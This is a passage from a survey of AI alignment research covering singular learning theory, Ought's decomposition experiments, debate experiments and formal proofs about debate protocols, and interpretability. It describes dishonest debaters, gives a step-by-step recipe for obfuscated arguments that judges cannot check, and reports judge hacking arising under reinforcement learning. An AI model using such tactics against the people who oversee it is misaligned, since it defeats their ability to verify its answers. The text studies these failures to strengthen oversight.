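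Some evidence on that question comes from outside the agenda. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues learned to translate between pairs of models that represent texts as lists of numbers, without using any text that both models had processed. This would hardly be possible if the models had organised language in unrelated ways. But all of them had learned from human writing, so they may share our abstractions because they copied them, whereas the hypothesis requires alien minds to arrive at the same concepts on their own.

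### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. The theory describes an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings and updates by Bayes' rule. After *n* examples, it favours regions of settings where the following quantity is low:

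*n* × *L* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the average error on the examples and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the region is. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2. In a neural network it can be far smaller, because changing the parameters in many directions doesn't affect the output. Since the learner's expected excess error on new data is about λ/*n*, a network with millions of parameters may generalise as if it had many fewer. The formula also implies sudden changes as *n* grows. With few examples the learner settles in a simple region with some error, but *n* × *L* grows faster than λ log *n*, so at some point the learner moves to a more complex and more accurate region.

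Some enthusiasts took this to explain why neural networks generalise so well. Joar Skalse disagreed in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argued that an explanation of generalisation has to show why networks favour functions that are correct in the real world, whereas this theory shows only that they favour functions with many equivalent parameter settings. His example was a machine that fits polynomials up to the fourth power of *x*. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of *x* is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for *x*⁴. A product is close to zero if any of its factors is, so the machine favours polynomials without high powers. If the order is reversed, with five factors for the constant and one for *x*⁴, the preference reverses too. The theory applies equally well to both machines, but only the first will do well on data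 from a straight line.

This objection to the claim about generalisation seems sound to me. But the people who use the theory for alignment rely mostly on a different claim, which Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others had made some months earlier in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). They proposed tracking λ during training to detect when a network acquires new internal structure. If a harmful disposition formed at such a point, overseers might catch it as it appeared, which would be useful even if nobody ever explained why networks generalise.

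The evidence for this narrower claim is fairly good for small models. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of small transformers and used it to divide training into stages. In a language model, these stages matched its progress from learning which word tends to follow which, to learning common phrases, to copying patterns from earlier in a text. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Urdshals and colleagues, found that estimates of λ also closely track how far larger language models can be compressed before their performance drops. This slightly weakens Skalse's objection, because it ties λ to an independent notion of simplicity. Nobody has yet shown that a change in λ would reveal a disposition such as deceptiveness.

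### What restating a theory can settle

Restatement helped natural abstractions most, because the theory was already mathematical enough for its critics to describe a missing theorem that somebody could then prove. Chan reported that shard theory lacked a precise definition of a shard, and Lang's definition was too broad to test. The maze team still looked for shards and found goals that depend on context, but without a precise definition people can disagree about whether those goals are shards. Skalse gave no numbered list, but he isolated singular learning theory's claim about generalisation, which made it easier to see that the alignment work could be sound even if that claim were false.

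The list of claims depends on who draws it up. Lang later read Chan's theses and found that his own list had left out the planner, the struggle between strategic and simpler shards, and the claim about architecture. A theory's supporters can also reject a claim once they see it in print. Lang had written that reinforcement learning does not create "graders", internal judges of how good a plan is, and a sympathetic reader objected that some algorithms plainly do. The reader thought the theory should include only the claim that agents rarely end up thinking mainly about how to get a high rating from the grader. That correction improved the theory, but a critic who had spent months refuting Lang's version would have been arguing against a claim the theory's supporters didn't believe.

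Readers also can't tell from a list of doubtful claims whether work on a theory should stop. Chan had reservations about all nine theses, yet he praised the team's ambition and wanted more projects like it. Soares, who had criticised shard theory himself, offered Chan $3,000 for the summary.

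## Experiments on decomposition and debate

Christiano and Yudkowsky had only intuitions about whether people can split hard problems into small pieces. Ought, a non-profit research organisation that Christiano supported with donations, ran experiments to find out. Language models were too weak to do the work, so people took the place of the AI systems.

### Ought's experiments

Wentworth's evidence against amplification included Ought's relay programming experiment, in which programmers took short turns at a coding problem and made little progress. Each continued from the previous person's work, and nobody at the top divided the problem into parts, so the experiment tested only part of amplification.

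Ought also asked participants to break a task into easier tasks, delegate those, and combine the answers. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), Ought stopped these experiments in March of that year because any task of interesting complexity needed an enormous tree of subtasks, and because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Ought therefore switched to splitting up the *evaluation* of answers that experts had already given.

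In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters, which is less than a full review. Two experts had read the review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to trick the judge with a wrong one, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which another judge had to choose between the experts' answers.

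After several months, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants did not discover good strategies by playing, and the strategies they did find often suited only music reviews. The trees grew too large here as well. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without producing an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore a single branch, which made the game much more like debate.

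The next experiment, by Ought (2020), was simpler and used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

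Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Even the 69% figure overstates the accuracy. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the researchers had to choose how to combine their estimates and what threshold to use for accepting a step. They made both choices after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices lowered accuracy to between 55% and 59%. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and was told to pick claims that suited the format.

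The mistakes are more informative than the score. One involved the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. Judges missed this gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation from a review can show that something is missing from an argument. The researchers thought it would help to let the opponent make their own claims, but had not tried it.

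If factored cognition works, longer arguments made of equally small steps should let judges settle harder questions. Ought could not show that arguments with subclaims did better than arguments with quotations alone, which scored 65%. The experiment therefore gives little support to either side of the dispute about amplification. It shows that people who check one step at a time can catch some bad arguments when the material is easy and each argument has about four steps.

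### Debates about physics

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI began testing debate with people in 2019. Their *Writeup* describes a contest between two people who understood a physics problem, with a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

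Barnes and colleagues first planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: what the workers guessed before reading anything, and what they concluded from a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan when debates failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. They decided that honesty needed a large and systematic advantage, and now aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They ran debates until something went wrong, described the failure precisely, changed the rules to prevent it, and started again.

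In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could evade questions. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. The new rules required each debater to state a few short claims and object to the other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, then to a dispute within that claim, and so on. Whoever won the last dispute won the debate.

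In narrow disputes, the dishonest debater could instead exploit ambiguous terms. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

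The remedy was cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers contradict each other, the opponent can show the judge. People can't be copied, so human debaters went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent. The researchers also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer.

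A debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. Attacking any one claim was useless because each was true. The researchers added another question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything said so far. The honest debater could move the debate to that question and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several smaller repairs as well:

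| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| The debaters argue over whether a loosely worded claim is "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| A debater who claims 99.99% certainty beats one who correctly says 98% | Scores reward accurate probabilities, not just wins |
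| An honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Each answer may assume that the opponent's earlier answers are correct |

These experiments were especially useful as criticism because each failure was specific enough for somebody to propose a repair. It is less clear how well the repairs worked, because the experimenters mostly tested the rules on themselves and a small group of contractors, and some rules relied on human debaters cooperating in good faith.

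### The obfuscated argument problem

One failure, the obfuscated argument, remained without a remedy. This is a long false argument with a few bad steps that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps each look fine and two debaters who disagree about whether it contains an error.

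Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to help your case if your opponent lets it pass.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
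4. Defend each of these new claims in the same way, and keep going.

Their version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false statement, and choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

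The debater can now split each claim again. To defend A, they choose another uncertain statement B and claim "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Both claims are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting "A implies F" in the same way gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the opponent should consider each one about 99.9% likely to be true.

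Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much when a single flaw can break the argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 10 steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound should be only about 50.3% confident after finding ten good steps. They would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw. Sampling works much better if the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. Ten checks would then expose a false conclusion about 65% of the time.

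#### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose the debaters argue about whether any smaller prime divides it.

The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number isn't prime, then proves that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts, that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test never calls a prime composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. They choose X so that both debaters consider these two claims about equally likely.

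At least one of the dishonest claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Someone who could always tell could find a factor by trying different values of X and narrowing the range. No known method can factor RSA-2048 in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater insists that the honest proof also contains a mistake they can't locate. Splitting the claims further doesn't settle the dispute, since every step of the honest proof is correct and almost every step of the dishonest argument is too.

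Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find, whereas factoring a huge number is notoriously hard. They were more worried about their physics questions, where they thought they could build arguments of this kind that a judge couldn't tell from honest ones. Honest arguments in physics were also long. In two examples, less than half of the tree was written out and it already had around 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

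#### How strong the evidence was

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. A physicist, for example, may sense from experience that somebody has set up a problem in a needlessly messy way, but have no step-by-step argument that would persuade a layperson. Another reader proposed that both sides write out their whole case in advance. This works only when the case is short enough to write out.

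Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for errors or could survive many of them, and that many important decisions are not supported by such an argument. They thought iterated amplification had the same weakness, because a team might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell without working through the whole tree of subquestions. Critics of amplification had looked for tasks that people can't split up, but this objection applies even to tasks they can split up, because the subquestions may not reveal whether the answer is right.

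The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people could construct such arguments at will. The team had written several, looked them over and found them convincing, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the problem is well established in logic, but in ordinary reasoning it is plausible and largely untested.

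### Later experiments with people and language models

Researchers at New York University and Anthropic were the next to take up debate on a large scale. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes part of that work. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman explained that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the debate should have led them to something they fully understand.

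Most of these experiments went back to reading comprehension. Only the debaters could read the passage, which made them artificial experts relative to the judge. The first results were poor. In 2022, researchers gave people one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, each with evidence from the passage, and found no gain in accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where human debaters argued over several turns about short stories. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time.

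Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in a similar task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a passage that the judge lacked, but on most other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

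These studies are good evidence that an opponent helps a judge who is missing information. They are much weaker evidence about whether judges can use debate to supervise reasoning they can't follow. A quotation can often settle a question about a story in one or two steps, so a dishonest debater has little opportunity to hide a flaw in a long argument. Barnes and colleagues had tried questions about texts in 2019, and chose physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since half the consultants argue for something false and nobody contradicts them.

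### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have paid closer attention to judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single system lowered it by 1.3%. Language models given the personas of such people were more accurate judges, at 78.5% after debate compared with 70.1% for the people.

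That result favours using models as judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives evidence against it, from five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is strong evidence on its own. The first is barely statistically significant by the usual test and the second is not significant, and about two in 40 such tests would be expected to pass by chance.

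Other recent work is also divided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for the kind of judge that gained little in the experiments just described, whereas *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) renews a concern about human judges from Irving and colleagues' original list of objections. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an effect that would help honest debaters if a system's beliefs are true.

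Debate is supposed to work by training systems, so experiments that train debaters matter more than those that only prompt them. A research update from July 2026, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports that reinforcement learning made the proposed answers more accurate but also led to judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If training strengthens both tendencies, an early rise in accuracy doesn't show which will dominate in a more capable system.

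### What a debate experiment should measure

In a 2025 discussion of a new protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, Barnes criticised how researchers had been testing debate. She wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and experiments that test whether the procedure gets the right answer with very high reliability. Most studies had instead tested whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

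The arithmetic supports her. Researchers need roughly 250 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 84% and 74%. But if judges were right in all of 30 debates, that would be good evidence of accuracy above 90%, because judges who were right exactly 90% of the time would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. With only 30 debates to run, researchers could let each one last for days.

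A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, which was responsible for the new protocol, largely agreed. He said that experiments on scalable oversight since Barnes and Christiano's work had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the obfuscated argument problem, and that researchers had therefore done too little empirical work on its details. If he is right, the gains reported up to then are not evidence that the problem is rare, because debaters will seldom produce obfuscated arguments when they aren't trying to and the questions leave no room for them.

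Because Barnes's standard uses only 30 questions, the result depends heavily on who chooses them and who plays the dishonest side. A weak dishonest debater would make any set of rules look reliable. Outsiders would need to pick the questions and have a good reason, perhaps a cash prize, to win as the dishonest debater.

Someone in the same discussion proposed questions that would test expert intuition more directly. Only the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide whether that proof uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different but valid proof, so checking each step for errors won't expose the lie. The honest debater has to convince the judge that a textbook author would have found the actual proof more natural, which is the kind of knowledge that Barnes feared debate could not bring out.

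## Proofs about what debate can verify

Experiments on debate have covered only a few kinds of question, and a dishonest debater in an experiment uses only the tricks that occur to them. A proof can cover every question of a given type and every possible strategy, provided the real situation meets its assumptions. Researchers have looked for such proofs using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Much of their work since 2020 has been an attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments.

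### A weak judge and two strong debaters

In the basic model, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It stands in for a person who can do only fairly quick checks. The debaters, Alice and Bob, are far more powerful programs that take opposite sides and exchange messages. Debate can settle a class of problems if the debater with the right answer can always win, whatever the other does.

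Later models treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. Researchers can then include questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw, without describing how people answer them. They only have to count the queries to the oracle.

The results involve five classes of problem:

| Class | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The judge can find the answer alone | Adding up a long column of figures |
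| NP | The judge can check a solution that somebody else supplies | A completed Sudoku |
| MA | Like NP, but the judge may also toss coins and accept a small risk of error | Whether a shorter formula always gives the same results as a long one, which the judge tests on random inputs |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns |
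| NEXP | A solution can be checked, but it may be exponentially long | Whether three colours are enough for a map so vast that only a short program can describe it |

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. One of their examples is counting the primes below a huge number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, so the other debater, Bob, points to that half and Alice splits it again. If the range runs up to 2^100, they reach a single number after about 100 rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime.

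Cross-examination, in which the judge or an opponent questions separate copies of a debater, extends this to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that a solution exists but is too long to write down. Bob names a place where her solution breaks a rule, and the judge asks separate copies of Alice for the few entries involved. Each copy sees only the position of one entry, so the copies have to answer from a single fixed solution. If no valid solution exists, that one breaks a rule somewhere, and a sufficiently powerful Bob can find where.

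Both results depend on Bob finding the flaw. In the prime-counting debate, he has to know which half contains the lie, and working that out may be as hard as counting the primes himself. The theorems give him unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. With limited power, he may face an obfuscated argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. In the worst case he then contributes nothing, and the judge can trust only arguments short enough to write out and check unaided, perhaps with random tests. This shrinks the class of problems debate can verify to MA, which many complexity theorists expect to be no larger than NP, the class a judge can verify with only one debater.

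### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write everything down. They explain the protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* with an example in which a researcher wants an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of what a person would say about each study. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question.

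The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the review takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves the debaters' computing and the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also proved a version for human judgement that varies from one occasion to the next, in which Alice predicts the probability of each answer.

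The weakness is the length of the argument. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from its training data that no person can follow, and the same reasoning may be too long to produce in steps that people can judge. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, for a million in total. If Bob picks one of the original steps and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in all. But if one of the original steps is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to examine all million steps.

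They considered letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the subproblems she relies on. If she claims that a huge number has no factor in some range, Bob can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of her the same question about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her bluffing. This works for factoring, but they found puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions for which Bob could not make up such questions. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make the protocol work in general.

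### Letting Bob be uncertain

In June 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, the protocol that the safety case sketch for debate relies on. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
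2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the subclaims. If his estimates imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they return to step 2.
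5. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates. The rewards grow in each round, so what happens near the bottom counts most.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns very little. An honest Alice can do better because she knows the answers. If Bob's estimates are dishonest, he must contradict either himself or, at the end, the human judge.

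This works only if Alice has a stable argument. In an argument with stability constant ρ, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 when two-thirds of them do, and a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps to hold has ρ = 1,000. If the argument is unstable, a dishonest Bob could shift each estimate by too little for Alice to exploit and still overturn the conclusion.

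The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false, so stability is necessary for completeness (an honest Alice can win) but not for soundness (a dishonest Alice cannot win). The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a lie on some of them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, revised July 2026) reports that the main theorem of an earlier version contained an error. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the corrected one limits how much the probability of each subclaim can change on its own. Three researchers who were not among the original inventors found and fixed the error.

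Even the corrected theorem doesn't show how to train Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct his strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step consults the true answers. They show that the resulting program would be reasonably small, so a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find it. Their upper bound on the program's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so with ten subclaims the factor is about a billion.

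#### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics when the first version appeared, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol did not solve the examples in the post that had introduced obfuscated arguments. The difficulty had always been to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore those honest arguments too.

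She also doubted that honest debaters can always find a stable argument for what they know. Christiano gave the example of a system that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. Such a system may identify a correct translation from countless small patterns but be unable to give a judge a short argument for it.

Her objection concerns how many true answers the protocol would discard, which no theorem settles. The soundness theorem still holds. The protocol's inventors had shown that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but whether most important questions have such evidence is an empirical matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for fuzzier ones, which would help with long proofs but not with the translator.

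### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at. For a calculation carried out by a circuit of *s* simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits for the values of the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that makes 23 bits.

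They proved that the same method works for every problem in PSPACE, because Alice can write out the judge's own reasoning and let Bob challenge one step of it. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely reduces this number.

For a million-bit question in which every bit matters, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 is enough however hard the problem is, but their formula allows up to 63 if the judge's original procedure needs a circuit with as many gates as the cube of the question's length. That is still tiny, and most of those bits tell the judge where Bob is pointing.

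The result suggests that debate requires little human time in the 2018 model. It doesn't address obfuscated arguments, because it again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Making sensitive arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol, which the three researchers who had repaired the stability theorem worked on with Brown-Cohen. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, says which are true, and combines them using a rule everyone has agreed on beforehand. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there until a person can judge what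 remains.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers, meaning at least 50, support some assumption. She is lying, and Bob does not know which papers she has misdescribed.

| | Alice says 66 papers support it | Alice says 50 papers support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest false subclaims among these, if the claim is false | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds a false one | 17 in 66, about 26% | At least 1 in 50, or 2% |
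| Sensitivity | 66/17, about 4 | 50 |

With 66 papers, a few random checks will probably expose Alice, but with 50, Bob might have to check every one, because a single false subclaim is enough to make the conclusion false. The protocol removes the need for this search by making Alice lose if she relies on such a narrow majority.

The quantity in the last row is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed equals the stability constant ρ. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the subclaims. In the first case, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, since any sensitive block must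 include at least 17 of them.

Bob also uses these weights to choose which subclaim to check, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has lied about form a sensitive block, so their combined weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He can do this without knowing which subclaims are false, though he does need to understand how the argument fits together.

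If the debate goes down *d* levels, he has to hit a false subclaim at every level, and the probability of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of catching a lie. Checking the entire tree would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

This protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Soundness holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other one does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this change to make training more stable. The protocol doesn't resolve Barnes's objection, because an honest Alice whose only argument is sensitive still loses.

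### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, anyone who treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to check the argument reliably. The bound holds for each such argument, so no protocol can get by with fewer questions on typical cases.

To see why, imagine two worlds. In one, human judgement supports everything at the bottom of Alice's tree. In the other, it differs on just enough claims to overturn her conclusion, and those claims lie where the checker is least likely to look. The two worlds look identical until the checker asks about one of those claims. Li and colleagues showed that a checker who asks *m* questions has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of noticing any difference. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a checker must ask at least 52 questions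 to be right 90% of the time in both worlds. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob.

The count includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say. A protocol could therefore ask an actual person a single question, as doubly-efficient debate does, but Bob would have to do the rest of the work. The proof also assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different.

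The lower bound strengthens Barnes's objection. She had argued that one protocol failed on certain honest arguments, and it now appears that every protocol of this kind must either reject them or require a search that may be too large to carry out. Any way around the bound must break one of its assumptions. Complexity theorists have obtained much stronger protocols for ordinary computations by inspecting the program being run, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement like this. They see more hope in using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which neither their protocol nor the black-box model exploits.

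### What the proofs assume

All these models define the right answer by what people would say, at least about the simplest claims. If people are consistently wrong about those claims, an honest debate will reach the wrong answer. One commenter on prover-estimator debate imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could phrase them to suit her side, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for contradicting himself. A reply gave a more realistic case, in which organisations use debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and the judges tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits debate, but nobody has shown that people are above that threshold.

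Unequal debaters are a problem mainly for prover-estimator debate. Bob's strategy there involves running Alice's strategy many times, so he has to be able to do whatever she can do. If she is a stronger or very different model, she may build arguments that he cannot assess. The sensitivity protocol is sound however strong Alice is, but it assumes that a person can easily verify that her subclaims would settle the claim. In Ought's film review experiment, judges accepted at least one argument whose subclaims did not settle the claim.

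The theorems are also about the best strategies, which training may not find. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could keep training from finding them. Both debaters learn to be honest, they gradually forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

Finally, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that requiring a correct verdict does not constrain everything a debater conveys to the judge during the debate.

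## Interpretability: arguments about its use and comparisons with simpler methods

A judge in a debate relies on the arguments the two systems present, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to check a system by examining its internals. Soares thought that only a much more ambitious version of this work could help with the sharp left turn. Other critics asked whether testing models from the outside could provide the same benefits with less effort.

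### Segerie's case against the theories of impact

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected most of them. He argued overall that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would dispute particular points, and Nanda was among those who gave him feedback.

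Segerie concentrated on auditing models for deception, which he considered the main reason people do interpretability research. In one well-known study, researchers traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They could explain why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why those two names are the likely candidates. Segerie could not see how collecting such explanations would expose a plan to deceive.

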